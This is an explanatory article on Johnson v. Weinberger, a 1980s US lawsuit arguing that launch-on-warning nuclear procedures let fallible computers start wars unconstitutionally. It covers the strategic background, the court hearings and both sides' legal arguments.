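# Johnson v. Weinberger: the lawsuit against launch on warning and reliance on computers

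## Launch on warning and the man who sued over it

*Johnson v. Weinberger* was a US federal lawsuit over launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles in retaliation after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, brought it in February 1984 against Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense. Johnson argued that the government's readiness to launch on an electronic warning meant fallible computers could start a nuclear war, and that this was unconstitutional. He lost in 1984 and again on appeal in 1985. A second suit ended in the same appeal court in 1988.

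"Launch on warning" means launching missiles after a warning of attack but before the first explosion. The term does not specify who gives the order, which could be a President, a general or, in the version that alarmed people most, a machine. The Pentagon usually preferred the term "launch under attack", which means launching while an attack is judged to be under way. People disagree about how far the two terms differ, and some writers of the time used them as synonyms.

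### Why anyone wanted it

Around 1980 the United States kept about a thousand Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos, most of them on the northern and central plains. These intercontinental ballistic missiles could reach the Soviet Union from American soil. The silos were fixed and Soviet planners knew where each one was, so the missiles were safe only as long as Soviet warheads were too inaccurate to land close enough to destroy them.

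That assumption became doubtful during the 1970s, as warheads became more accurate and a single missile began to carry several of them. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo to be sure of destroying it, one missile with ten warheads threatens five silos. The attacker can then, in principle, destroy most of the other side's land-based missiles using a fraction of its own. American planners feared such a "first strike".

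The United States had three main ways to avoid losing its missiles in their silos, which Schaefer (1981) described in *'Launch On Warning'*, an article in *Science for the People*, a magazine by and for activist scientists. It could try to shoot down the incoming warheads near the silos. That was expensive and technically doubtful, an arms treaty restricted it, and it meant setting off interceptors, possibly nuclear ones, over American territory. It could make the missiles mobile. The plan at the time was to shuttle a large new missile, the MX, among many shelters so that Soviet planners would not know which ones to hit, but this would have been expensive and taken years to build, and the Soviet Union could have responded by adding enough warheads to hit every shelter. Or the United States could fire the missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived. Schaefer opposed all three and wrote as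 a campaigner, but she set out the case for launching early quite fairly, which was that it needed no new weapon and looked defensive.

The argument for launch on warning is that it deters an attack. A Soviet planner who expects the American silos to be empty by the time his warheads land has no reason to fire at them. On this view the missiles never have to be launched on a warning, because the Soviet belief that they would be is enough to deter an attack. But the threat has to be credible, which requires real procedures and crews ready to launch.

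Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the US government on weapons, was the most prominent defender of launch on warning that Schaefer discussed. He argued that if the Soviet Union had already fired all its missiles, its silos would be empty and there would be no point in aiming at them. Missiles held for launch on warning would therefore be aimed at other targets, which in most versions of the scheme were cities, and so would be no use in a surprise attack on Soviet missiles. Garwin thought this made launch on warning morally better than the alternatives. He conceded that some chance of error would remain even with the elaborate safeguards he proposed, but judged the risk worth taking.

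Critics objected to launch on warning for different reasons. In a 1979 study, the Rand Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the US military, objected that launch under attack would let the Soviets control when the American missiles were used. This objection came from people who wanted more options for fighting a war, and Schaefer, who wanted fewer, was unimpressed by it. Paul Warnke, a former head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that no sane aggressor would see an advantage in destroying the land-based missiles, because they were less than a third of American nuclear forces and the rest were in submarines and bombers. If he was right, there was little for launch on warning to protect. Herbert York, once director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had granted in 1969 that the system was technically feasible, but he feared how it would respond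 to a small or accidental attack, or to no attack at all. William Perry, who ran Pentagon research until early 1981 and was an enthusiast for military electronics, said that launch on warning "amounts to turning over the decision to start World War III".

Supporters of the MX used the same fear to argue for the missile. *The Economist* responded to a false alert in June 1980 by calling launch on warning "madness" and recommending the MX as the solution. In October 1981 President Reagan decided to put the MX into ordinary fixed silos, at least at first. Schaefer saw at once that this brought back the original problem and the temptation to solve it by launching early.

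### From the sensor to the President

An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from the Soviet Union to the American plains. A missile from a submarine near the coast takes much less, usually estimated at several minutes to about a quarter of an hour, depending on distance. According to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985) hearing, John Penrose, the government's lawyer, told the judges that a missile fired from a submarine off Washington would land "in three minutes this year, maybe 90 seconds next year". He offered no source, and the claim reads as an advocate's worst case.

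Soviet submarine missiles of the period were not accurate enough to seriously threaten silos, but they could hit Washington and kill the people with the authority to order a launch, which Penrose called a "decapitation" attack. An attack on the silos would have taken perhaps thirty minutes to arrive, but the President might have had far less time to respond.

Several steps had to be completed in that time. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engines and could report a launch soon after ignition. Ground radars picked up the missiles later in their flight, providing a second, physically different kind of evidence. Both sets of data went to four command posts: the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and a reserve site for it. Computers at NORAD converted the raw signals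 into a form that officers could read on a screen and sent the results to the other posts. Errors at this stage produced the false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980.

When a sensor reported a possible missile, duty officers at the command posts evaluated the report on a conference call. The lowest level, the missile display conference, was routine. If the report still looked threatening, the officers moved up to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior commanders. The next level, the missile attack conference, would bring in the President. Only the President, or someone acting with his authority, could order a launch, and the order went to the launch crews in code. According to Schaefer, the crews then take verification codes and keys out of strongboxes and check the codes against the order. If two pairs of officers turn their keys within a few seconds of each other,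 the missile launches and nobody can call it back.

Every stage uses up some of the thirty minutes, and the President gets what is left. York thought that launch on warning would reduce him to a "preprogrammed President". Nigel Calder, a British science writer whom Schaefer also cited, thought instead that a President shown overwhelming evidence of an attack might still refuse to act until the first warheads exploded. Schaefer considered such hesitation human wisdom, and she noted that it would defeat the purpose of launch on warning. She was less consistent about who decides, writing that launch on warning would leave the decision entirely to machines and, in the next sentence, that most versions would let the President say yes or no. Johnson's case would depend partly on whether a yes or no given in a few minutes is a decision at all.

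### Clifford Johnson and his backers

Most of what is known about Johnson's motives comes from a message he posted on a Stanford electronic bulletin board on 21 August 1985, six weeks after the appeal hearing, titled "Can a computer declare war?" Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, reprinted it a week later in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an email digest he had just started about how computers fail and hurt people (Neumann, 1985).

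Johnson described himself there, in the third person, as a Londoner and computer professional who acted because cruise missiles were deployed in his home town. Taken literally, that cannot be quite right, because the first American ground-launched cruise missiles in Britain went to Greenham Common, an air base some fifty miles west of London. But they arrived in November 1983, three and a half months before he filed his complaint, so the timing fits. The deployment also helps explain why a Londoner would sue the American Secretary of Defense over launch procedures, since both the missiles near his home and the procedures were American. His lawyer later told the appeal court that the complaint covered cruise missiles as well as the long-range ones.

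Johnson's profession shaped the complaint as much as his origins did. He challenged what he called launch-on-warning capability, rather than nuclear weapons as such or nuclear strategy in general. He defined this capability with some care as any set of procedures under which the United States might launch "non-recoverable" nuclear missiles in retaliation, on an electronically generated warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. The definition excludes bombers, because a commander can recall them, and missiles that only intercept other missiles, because they do not retaliate. It also excludes launches during a war that has already started. Because the definition rests on procedures, it applies whether the Pentagon calls its plan launch on warning, launch under attack or something else.

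He had help from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group of computer specialists who wanted a say in how governments used their technology. According to Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records M1633* (2019), its members began organising in 1981, incorporated in 1983 and dissolved the group in May 2013. CPSR later became known for its work on privacy and the internet, but the Public Sphere Project, in a retrospective, described its original focus as artificial intelligence in "battle management" and the possibility of launch on warning. Johnson's lawsuit was therefore close to the group's main purpose.

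It is less clear how much CPSR did for him. Johnson credited the group with "advice and endorsement". The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), a column of short news items, described him as "backed by" it. Neither account mentions CPSR paying for the case, supplying a lawyer or joining as a plaintiff. Johnson's phrase is the more exact of the two and suggests a modest role. The group's papers at Stanford include a folder titled "Doomsday lawsuit", which is very likely about this case.

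CPSR did produce arguments that Johnson could use. In June 1984, four months after he filed, its chapter in Madison, Wisconsin, issued *Computer Unreliability and Nuclear War*, a paper that Larry Travis, a professor of computer science, and seven colleagues had first prepared for a 1983 symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war. Other computer professionals thought such pessimism went too far. In the same issue of Neumann's digest, Martin Moore, who had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral, pointed out that nobody could fully test the existing early-warning software either, but he thought careful engineering could still make the risk acceptable. He wrote that some system, perhaps a launch-on-warning system, would sooner or later have life-and-death authority over the planet, and that good engineers should build it. Moore and Johnson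 agreed that such software would go into service without a realistic test, but they drew opposite conclusions from this.

### The two suits

Johnson filed the first suit without a lawyer, but Claudia Brisson represented him on appeal. The district court dismissed the case before Weinberger filed an answer to the factual claims, and Brisson reminded the appeal judges that they therefore had to take those claims as true.

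| Date | Step | Court |
|---|---|---|
| 29 February 1984 | Johnson files the first suit, representing himself | Federal district court |
| 18 July 1984 | The judge dismisses it as raising a political question | Federal district court |
| 10 July 1985 | Judges Ferguson, Norris and Wiggins hear the appeal; Claudia Brisson argues for Johnson, Assistant US Attorney John Penrose for Weinberger | Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, San Francisco, No. 84-2495 |
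| November 1985 | The judges uphold the dismissal on a different ground | Ninth Circuit |
| 1988 | The second suit ends in an opinion by Judge Beezer | Ninth Circuit, 851 F.2d 233 |

The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In its 1988 opinion, Judge Beezer described the person appealing as a California resident who objected to how the United States was carrying out its strategic defence policy, specifically to launch on warning.

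Brisson told the judges in 1985 that the appeal raised two issues. The first was whether the case was justiciable, meaning fit for a court to decide. The second was whether Johnson had standing, which requires a concrete injury of his own that a court could remedy. On justiciability, the government relied on the political-question doctrine, under which US courts leave some questions to Congress or the President because the Constitution or practical limits put them outside judicial competence. A court that applies the doctrine dismisses the case without deciding which side is right.

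## Johnson's case: a computer warning would start a war that Congress never declared

Johnson asked the district court to declare launch-on-warning capability unconstitutional in peacetime. He sought a declaratory judgment, which states what the law is without ordering anyone to act. His complaint had two counts, one based on the Constitution and the other on the United Nations Charter. The message that Neumann reprinted contains the full text of the first count but only Johnson's summary of the second.

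Johnson also posted a transcript of the July 1985 appeal hearing. It needs to be read with care because it is his own copy, with his corrections in brackets, and a few of those corrections add words to the judges' remarks. At one point it reads only "Something missing". "Justiciable" appears as "justifiable", and "a time of peace" as "atomic peace". These errors are probably honest, since one of the judges had opened the session by complaining about the acoustics and warning that the object in front of the lawyers was not a microphone. The transcript also labels every judge "The Court", so it is hard to tell which of the three was speaking.

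### What counts as launch-on-warning capability

Johnson packed the definition into one sentence, and the case depended on its clauses.

Johnson began by defining a launch-on-warning capability as "any set of procedures" under which a launch "may occur". He therefore did not have to show that the United States would launch on warning, or that anyone in the government wanted to. A President who kept the option open but had privately decided never to use it would still have the capability.

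Johnson's case covers only retaliatory launches. It leaves out an American first strike, although a President who ordered one without asking Congress would be starting a war more plainly than any computer error could. It also leaves out plans to use nuclear weapons first in Europe, which were publicly known. *Nuclear War Powers* (Raven-Hansen, 1989), a law journal essay on who may constitutionally start a nuclear war, quotes four former officials who wrote in 1982 that the United States had made plans to be the first to use nuclear weapons there if necessary. Johnson presumably left these plans out because a human being would decide to carry them out.

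The missiles must be non-recoverable, so whatever judgment anyone is going to exercise has to come before the launch.

The launch must also come before anyone has "conclusively confirmed" that actual hostilities have begun, and Johnson did not define conclusive confirmation. Satellites and radars are both electronic, so on the natural reading agreement between them would never be enough. A defender of launch on warning could fairly reply that two independent sensors detecting the same missiles is the most confirmation a President will get while he still has missiles to launch. Brisson told the judges that actual hostilities meant actual fighting, with guns or nuclear warheads, which supports the stricter reading.

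Johnson's definition of launch on warning does not require a computer to make the decision. It would also cover a President who studied the data for ten minutes and then gave the order himself. Later in the complaint, Johnson alleges as a matter of fact that there is so little time that computers effectively decide.

The word "peacetime" is not in the definition either. Johnson put it in the paragraph alleging that the government threatened to use the capability, and again in his request to the court. It became important at the hearing, where Brisson said the whole complaint depended on its being a time of peace.

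### The constitutional count

Put in order, the first count runs as follows.

1. Under Article I of the Constitution, Congress has the power to declare war. Under Article II, the President is Commander in Chief of the armed forces.
2. The government presumes that it may have launch-on-warning capability in peacetime, and its use by the Secretary of Defense and his successors is "openly threatened and certainly possible".
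3. The time for a response is now so short that neither the President nor his agents can bring competent judgment to bear.
4. The capability is therefore "essentially autonomous", and there is a substantial probability that a computer-related error will cause an accidental nuclear war.
5. A probability of that size substantially surrenders both the power of Congress to declare war and the President's ability to command. The capability is unconstitutional on both grounds.
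6. The threat gravely endangers Johnson's own life and property.

Johnson attached as evidence a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, which counted 3,703 routine missile display conferences in eighteen months. The appeal judges had to take his factual claims as true, which left them to assess the legal inference in the fifth step, that a risk of accidental war amounts to giving away a constitutional power.

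Johnson's first objection, under Article I, is that a launch on a mistaken warning would put the country into a nuclear war before Congress could vote on it. His second, under Article II, is that a President who has time only to approve what a screen shows him is no longer commanding the armed forces, because commanding them involves deciding what they do. Brisson called this an unconstitutional delegation of the President's power to a computer.

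One of the judges stated the theory more clearly than Brisson had, while explaining it to the government's lawyer. He said that a launch-on-warning capability would let the country commit an act of war without anybody deciding to. Setting it up would therefore be a decision to fight a nuclear war if something happened beyond any leader's control, which would effectively be a declaration of war without Congress. On this theory, the violation occurs when the government adopts the procedures rather than when it launches, which suits a lawsuit much better because going to court after a launch would be useless.

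But the judge's restatement made the claim stronger than Johnson's, because it described a system in which no human being takes part in the decision. Johnson had alleged only that there was too little time for competent judgment, so a President might still approve the launch. If a hurried approval still counts as a presidential decision, the Article II objection is much weaker. The Article I objection survives, because Congress has not declared the war whether a machine or a misinformed President starts it.

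Johnson's reliance on probability raises another difficulty, because every way of keeping nuclear weapons carries some chance of an accident. If any chance of accidental war is enough to surrender Congress's war power, it is hard to see which arrangement would be lawful. Johnson therefore has to rely on the chance being "substantial", but the complaint contains no figure for it. One of the judges accepted that the machines were fallible but said the same was true of every machine people use, including automobiles. The comparison is poor, because a car crash does not commit the country to war, but it shows that Johnson was not going to win on fallibility alone.

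### The Charter count

In the second count, Johnson alleged a violation of Article 2(3) of the United Nations Charter, which requires member states to settle their disputes peacefully, without endangering international peace and security, or justice. The United States ratified the Charter in 1945, and the Constitution makes ratified treaties part of the law of the land. Johnson seems to have reasoned that a country that keeps its missiles ready to fire on an unconfirmed warning endangers the peace every day, whether or not it ever fires them.

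The Article 2(3) count had one advantage over the constitutional count, which was that it did not require deciding whether Congress or the President holds a particular power. It also had serious weaknesses. Article 2(3) is about how states settle disputes, and an accidental launch is not an attempt to settle one. American courts are reluctant to let private citizens enforce general treaty obligations that Congress has not written into domestic law. They also treat a later statute as overriding an earlier treaty, so if Congress had knowingly funded the capability, it might have defeated the count without meaning to. Raven-Hansen noted that some scholars thought international law prohibited the use of nuclear weapons, but he saw no consensus for that view. He also thought that customary international law would not override Congress and the President acting together.

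By the time of the hearing, the case was about the Constitution. Brisson did not mention the Charter, and the judges did not ask about it.

### What the Vietnam cases offered

Brisson had barely started on the false alerts when a judge asked her about *Baker v. Carr*, the 1962 Supreme Court decision that sets out the tests for a political question. She cited three Vietnam War lawsuits in response: *Mottola v. Nixon*, *Atlee v. Laird* and *Massachusetts v. Laird*. In all three, the plaintiffs argued that the President was fighting a war that Congress had never declared, and the government replied that courts could not rule on the question.

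Brisson argued that even the courts that declined to intervene in the Vietnam War had first looked at what Congress had done. They found that Congress had supported the war, through the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of 1964 and by funding it, so there was no conflict between Congress and the President for a judge to resolve. Congress had not explicitly approved launch on warning, she said, and did not control how the President spent money on it, so the judges had no consensus to defer to and no reason to stand aside.

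This is a fair account of *Massachusetts v. Laird*, in which the federal appeals court in Boston held in 1971 that the President did not breach the Constitution by fighting an undeclared war with steady support from Congress. The ruling is an incomplete precedent for Johnson, though, because the judges did not decide what would happen if Congress and the President disagreed. Johnson could show only that Congress had been silent, not that it had objected.

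*Mottola v. Nixon* was closer to what Johnson needed. Three military reservists and a man eligible for the draft had sued to stop American operations in Cambodia and to establish that they could refuse to take part. District Judge Sweigert (1970) refused the government's request to dismiss the case. He distinguished whether the war was wise, which no court could decide, from whether the branch with the constitutional authority to start it had done so. Johnson needed the same distinction because he could not ask a judge to rule that launch on warning was bad strategy.

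Several of the main arguments for presidential war-making that Sweigert also reviewed bear directly on launch on warning. The government's defenders had argued that Congress ratified the war by continuing to fund it. Sweigert set against this the reply that Congress was voting under pressure, with troops already in the field, and that such votes fell short of explicit approval. The reply is weaker for Johnson, because no troops were under fire when Congress funded early-warning satellites. But funding a satellite is not obviously approval of the procedures for acting on what it detects, and Brisson tried to make this point by arguing that Congress did not control the spending.

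Another argument in *Mottola* was that formal declarations of war were out of date in the nuclear age, because a declaration could bring in the enemy's allies or lead other countries to overreact. Sweigert described the counterargument that Congress could declare a limited war and specify its objectives. A limited declaration does not help when missiles arrive in thirty minutes or less, but under Johnson's theory Congress could vote on the procedures in peacetime and would not have to debate while missiles were in flight.

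*Mottola* hurt Johnson most where Sweigert called it "obviously correct" that the President may repel an attack on the United States on his own initiative when there is no time to consult Congress. If Soviet missiles really are on their way, a President who fires back can claim this power. One can object that retaliation repels nothing, since it does not stop warheads already in flight, but a court would be unlikely to let the response to a nuclear attack depend on the meaning of "repel". The Article I objection is therefore strongest when the warning is false, because then there is no attack to repel and the United States has started the war. So Johnson's constitutional argument had to rely on the false alerts as well as the text of the Constitution.

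Brisson's argument was weaker when she told the judges that *Mottola* and *Atlee* had found the issue justiciable and sent it back for a decision on the merits. Sweigert had ruled roughly that way in *Mottola* in 1970, but the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the court Brisson was now addressing. In 1972 Judge Trask and two colleagues reversed Sweigert's order because the plaintiffs had not shown an injury of their own from the Cambodian operation. No judge at Johnson's hearing raised the reversal.

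*Atlee v. Laird* (1972) went the other way. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania traced the political-question doctrine back to *Marbury v. Madison* and an 1849 case about a rebellion in Rhode Island, then dismissed the challenge to the war as a political question. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion in 1973. Brisson may have been thinking of an earlier stage of the litigation, or the transcript, which is garbled at this point, may misreport her.

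The reversal in *Mottola* also shows how vulnerable Johnson was on standing. Sweigert had allowed the three reservists to sue because the government could order them to Vietnam at any time, and he thought the man who was merely eligible for the draft might not qualify. Johnson was a civilian and faced no such order. Brisson told the judges that the danger threatened "not only" Johnson "but all of us", which was a poor argument for standing because judges are wary of plaintiffs whose injury is the same as everybody else's.

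### The judges' questions

Three lines of questioning caused Brisson trouble. The one with the most serious consequences was whether the thing she was attacking existed.

A judge told Johnson's lawyer that, as he read the complaint, she was not alleging that a launch-on-warning capability already existed. "Oh, we are," she replied. He asked whether she meant that it existed at that moment, or only that the government was spending money on developing it. She fell back on the wording of the complaint, that it was openly threatened and certainly possible. The judge called this conclusory and said that anything was possible. She agreed when he suggested that the capability was under development and might be implemented at some point. When he added that it was not implemented now, she said no, but went on to say that the capability was there, that the equipment was in place and its use was a matter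 of orders, and that Johnson might have to amend the complaint to make this clear.

So within about a minute she had both asserted and denied that launch-on-warning capability existed. The confusion came from Johnson's drafting. He wrote that the capability "is now subject to" a short response time, as if it existed, but his direct allegation was about threat and possibility. He would have done better to state plainly that the procedures were in place, which was probably true. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified government documents, has shown that the war plan contained a launch-under-attack option by 1979, but Johnson could not have proved this in 1985.

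That problem of proof shaped Brisson's answers on relief. When a judge asked whether Johnson wanted an injunction to stop the executive branch from implementing "what is now only a discussion", she said that for the time being he wanted only a declaration. Under her plan, Johnson would not try to prove what orders military personnel were following. He would rely on public statements and published reports of the procedures, and ask the court to declare that such procedures, if anyone had ordered them, were unconstitutional. Members of the armed forces who felt bound to respect that declaration might then come forward to testify, and a plaintiff could seek an injunction based on their evidence.

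This was a clever way around military secrecy, since it asked for a ruling on the law first and left the classified facts until someone was willing to supply them. But avoiding the need to prove that the procedures existed made Brisson's request more hypothetical. It came close to asking for an advisory opinion, a ruling on a hypothetical question, which US federal courts may not give. She could have answered that the threats were public facts and did harm whether or not anyone carried them out. She said that Johnson wanted to prove the threat, but did not explain why a threat to do something unconstitutional would itself be unconstitutional.

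The third difficulty was what Congress could do about launch on warning. A judge asked what would make it constitutional. The transcript breaks off before Brisson's reply, but she evidently went on to discuss a vote by Congress. She said that under the Vietnam cases, such a vote would make moot Johnson's objection that Congress had not declared war. It would not answer his other objection, because the Constitution makes the President the Commander in Chief. If the procedures take the decision away from him and give it to a computer, Congress cannot make that constitutional by agreeing to it.

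The distinction is sound but limited. A branch can consent to the use of its own power but cannot give away someone else's. A judge immediately pointed out the awkward consequence that the policy being challenged would then be impossible in any circumstances. Johnson was asking the court to put launch on warning beyond the reach of both elected branches, on the claim that a President who acts on a computer's warning is not really deciding. That claim concerns human judgment under pressure, which the Vietnam cases do not address.

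Brisson may also have conceded more than she had to. In *Mottola*, Sweigert had set out, without ruling on it, an argument that Congress cannot give the President general permission to start wars at his discretion, because the Constitution requires an act of Congress for each one. Brisson could have used it to argue that even a vote to approve launch on warning would be invalid under Article I, since Congress would be agreeing in advance to a war against an enemy it could not name, over an attack that might not have happened. The case for an absolute ban would still have rested on contested law, but it would not have depended only on the President's state of mind.

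Asked whether she would ever accept a nuclear strike, she said that the legal theory applied only where there were no actual hostilities. But nuclear war between the superpowers might well have grown out of fighting that had already begun, for example in Europe. Johnson's declaration would have protected nobody in that case, even though the same computers would have been producing the warnings. A launch on a false alert during a conventional war would be just as much a mistake. The peacetime limit made sense under Article I, because in a declared war Congress has already voted. It makes less sense under Article II, since a President must command his missiles in wartime too.

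The judges found a similar gap with missile defence. Brisson confirmed that the declaration he wanted would not cover even "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a defence partly based in space. Such a system would have had to act faster than any launch procedure, leaving the President less room to decide. If handing a decision to a computer violates Article II, it is not clear why interceptors should be exempt.

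The cases differ in how much damage a mistake can do. In the issue of Neumann's digest that carried Johnson's complaint, the computer scientist Jim Horning reported on a day he had spent with the Pentagon panel studying software for Star Wars. One comment he noted was that if the defensive lasers ran amok, the worst they could do was hit some innocent launch or satellite. That is a reason to fear automated retaliation more than automated defence. But it concerns starting wars, so it belongs with the Article I objection, which Brisson had just said Congress could cure.

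### The second complaint

Johnson filed the second suit in the federal district court for Northern California, probably in 1986, based on its docket number. No copy of the complaint seems to be available, so his changes from the first suit have to be inferred from two short descriptions by other people.

In the 1988 appeal opinion, Beezer referred to the "implementation" of launch on warning. Raven-Hansen summarised the complaint in a footnote as asserting that an alleged launch-on-warning policy "unconstitutionally predelegates the nuclear war power". Predelegation means authorising someone in advance to use nuclear weapons without a further order from the President.

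If these descriptions are accurate, Johnson changed his argument in response to the judges' questions. In 1984 he challenged a capability that the government threatened to use, and in 1986 he challenged a policy that he said it was carrying out. This answered the objection that he was complaining about only a possibility, but he then had to show that a classified policy existed.

Predelegation also gave the argument a more familiar legal form, because scholars had already written about whether a President could give military commanders advance authority to fire. Federal law lets the President delegate his functions to certain senior officials if he does so in writing and publishes the delegation. Raven-Hansen noted that any predelegation of nuclear authority was classified and therefore unpublished, and that some scholars thought this alone made it unlawful. He also gave the counter-argument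 that the Atomic Energy Act allows the government to keep such information secret and overrides the duty to publish. A computer is not one of the officials to whom the President may delegate, so in theory Johnson's case was stronger than a challenge to delegation to commanders. But he first had to show that the computer was receiving a delegation, and the government could say that the computer only supplied information to a President who still made the decision.

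A claim of predelegation may also have the advantage of not depending on how often the computers go wrong, because a President who has given the decision away has done so even if every warning is accurate. It is uncertain whether Johnson dropped the argument from accidental war, since the only evidence for what he left out is a footnote and an opening sentence. Neither mentions the United Nations Charter.

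## The government's case: the decision belongs to Congress and the President

John Penrose, replying to Brisson, told the judges that the question was whether courts should rule on launch on warning, not whether the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling in which the Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. The government's written papers from the two suits do not seem to be publicly available, so the transcript of the Ninth Circuit hearing is the best record of its position. Penrose was constantly interrupted and ran out of time, and parts of his case were stronger than he made them sound.

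### The six tests of *Baker v. Carr*

Both sides accepted *Baker v. Carr* as the leading authority on political questions. Voters in Tennessee had complained that the state had not redrawn its legislative districts for sixty years, which left city voters badly under-represented. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear their case. Justice Brennan, who wrote the opinion, went through the earlier political-question cases and drew six tests from them. A question may be political if any one of these is true and inseparable from the case:

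1. The text of the Constitution gives the issue to Congress or the President.
2. Judges cannot find a workable legal standard for deciding it.
3. Judges could not decide it without first making a policy choice that is not theirs to make.
4. Judges could not decide it without showing a lack of respect for another branch.
5. There is an unusual need to follow, without question, a political decision that another branch has already made.
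6. The country could be embarrassed if different branches gave different answers.

Brennan also warned that a case does not become a political question merely because it touches on foreign relations.

Penrose claimed that Johnson's suit failed nearly all of the tests. He argued at length that the Constitution gives military affairs to the other branches, but the judges stopped him after one sentence on the lack of a workable standard. He never reached the remaining tests, two of which suited his case. A judge ruling on launch on warning would have to weigh the danger of an accidental war against the danger of inviting an attack, which looks like a policy choice. And if a court forbade what the Secretary of Defense was threatening to do, Soviet planners would get conflicting messages from the same government.

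### Who controls military affairs

Besides the powers that Johnson relied on, the Constitution lets Congress raise and fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and it gives the courts no military role. Because procedures for launching missiles are a military matter, Penrose concluded that they belong to the two elected branches.

One judge repeatedly objected that the Constitution gives only Congress the power to declare war. Penrose answered that military affairs belong to "the executive and the legislature", but Johnson was asking which of the two had the power to set up launch on warning. If the Constitution gives a matter to a single branch, a court can leave it to that branch. Here, declining to rule left the matter with the President, whose authority over it Johnson disputed.

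Penrose tried to avoid the problem by arguing that the suit was not about declaring war. He said that Johnson accepted the President's power to launch missiles in some circumstances without a declaration, and objected only to launching before the incoming missiles had landed or on a signal from electronic sensors. This was partly right, since Brisson had just agreed that the complaint would not apply if the country were already at war. But Penrose left out the complaint's allegation that the risk of an accident surrenders Congress's power to declare war.

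He could have made a better argument from Congress's inaction. In *Judicial Rulings on the War Power*, a history written for the Congressional Research Service, Fisher (1999) found that when courts avoided war-power cases, Congress as an institution had usually not confronted the President with restrictive legislation. Courts had made clear that they would not intervene unless the two branches were in real conflict and Congress had used all its own remedies. Fisher was describing lawsuits by individual members of Congress, and a private citizen is in a weaker position. Congress could have banned launch on warning or refused to fund it, but it had done neither. This argument does not require claiming that war powers are outside the law.

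Fisher did not think that courts generally side with the President, however. In 1804 the Supreme Court held a navy captain, George Little, liable for damages after he seized a Danish ship sailing from a French port. President Adams had ordered the navy to seize ships going to or from French ports, but Congress had authorised seizing only ships going to them. Courts do sometimes judge military orders, then, but the judges in Little's case could compare the order with a statute, and Johnson had no statute to offer.

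### Launching without a declaration

Penrose also argued that the President may fight limited wars on his own authority. He cited the War Powers Resolution of 1973, under which a President who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and, in general, withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. When a judge asked whether launching a nuclear missile would be a limited action, Penrose said it would be limited in time, and the judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone."

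The sixty days give Congress time to stop a war it does not want, but a nuclear war would probably be over before the President's first report was due. Penrose was more convincing when he said that nobody seriously expects Congress to debate and declare a nuclear war before it starts, which is surely true when the other side strikes first.

A judge then supported the government's argument with a hypothetical. He asked Penrose to imagine that, around 1940, many aircraft identified as bombers from a country with which relations were very tense had flown over American soil. (Johnson's transcript adds "at Pearl Harbor" in brackets.) The judge asked whether the President would have to wait for the bombs to fall and for Congress to meet before sending up interceptors, and Penrose said he would not. The judge then asked whether the President could also destroy the foreign airfield the bombers had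 come from without calling Congress. Penrose said that the Constitution would not stop him.

The interceptors in this hypothetical are consistent with Johnson's argument, since his definition excluded weapons that only intercept. Destroying the airfield is harder for him to explain, because it would be retaliation on foreign soil before the first bomb had landed. If the President may do that, it is hard to see why he must wait for a warhead to explode before launching a missile.

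The hypothetical has good historical support. According to Fisher, the Constitution's drafters first gave Congress the power to "make" war. They changed the word to "declare" after one of them objected that a legislature would be too slow in an emergency, and this left the President free to repel sudden attacks. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, which upheld President Lincoln's blockade of the Confederacy, the Supreme Court held that a President facing invasion must meet force with force without waiting for Congress. *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, a law review article, describes how theory and practice moved further in this direction after the Second World War, as overseas bases and alliances widened the area that Presidents claimed to be defending. It also describes nuclear weapons as a challenge to this way of thinking.

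But the judge had assumed that the aircraft really were bombers, and Johnson thought a President could not know in time whether a warning was true. The judge recognized this problem himself. He said everybody feared that modern missiles might leave no opportunity for human judgment, so that the United States might respond to "a nonattack" and start the war rather than defend itself.

The government's best precedent for defending a President who launched because of a false warning was *Martin v. Mott* (1827), which Penrose did not cite. In that case, a dispute over calling out the state militia in the War of 1812, the Supreme Court held that only the President could decide whether the emergency existed, and that his decision bound everybody else. His power to call out the militia covered imminent danger of invasion as well as invasion itself. Fisher pointed out that this power came from an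 act of Congress, and Congress had passed no such act about launching missiles on a warning.

A later case suggests that judges are still reluctant to review a President's mistakes of this kind. In 1998 the United States destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant with cruise missiles, asserting that it was linked to Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued for compensation. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case as a political question, and the owners lost again when all nine judges reheard it, in opinions by Griffith, Ginsburg and Kavanaugh (2010). Four of the nine agreed with the result but did not join the majority's reasoning. If judges will not decide whether a missile strike was a mistake, they are unlikely to decide in advance how probable a mistake is. But in both *Martin* and the Sudanese case, the courts protected a decision that a President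 had made, and Johnson alleged that launch on warning would leave no time to make one.

### The argument from appropriations

When a judge asked whether setting up launch on warning required Congress's approval, Penrose said that it "would necessarily have the approval of Congress", because Congress was paying for the research and equipment. If that funding counted as approval, the government's argument would be strong. In the 1952 steel seizure case, Justice Jackson wrote that the President's power is at its greatest when Congress has authorised what he does. Johnson would then have been challenging both elected branches.

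The judge did not accept this argument, saying there were "20 million cases on the books" holding that an appropriation is not approval of anything. He greatly exaggerated, since funding had counted as support in *Massachusetts v. Laird*. The War Powers Resolution was a bigger problem for Penrose, who had just cited it. Under the Resolution, nobody may infer authority to send forces into hostilities from an appropriation unless the appropriation specifically grants that authority. A missile is arguably not a force sent into hostilities in the Resolution's sense, but the government could not easily rely on the Resolution for the sixty days and ignore its rule about appropriations.

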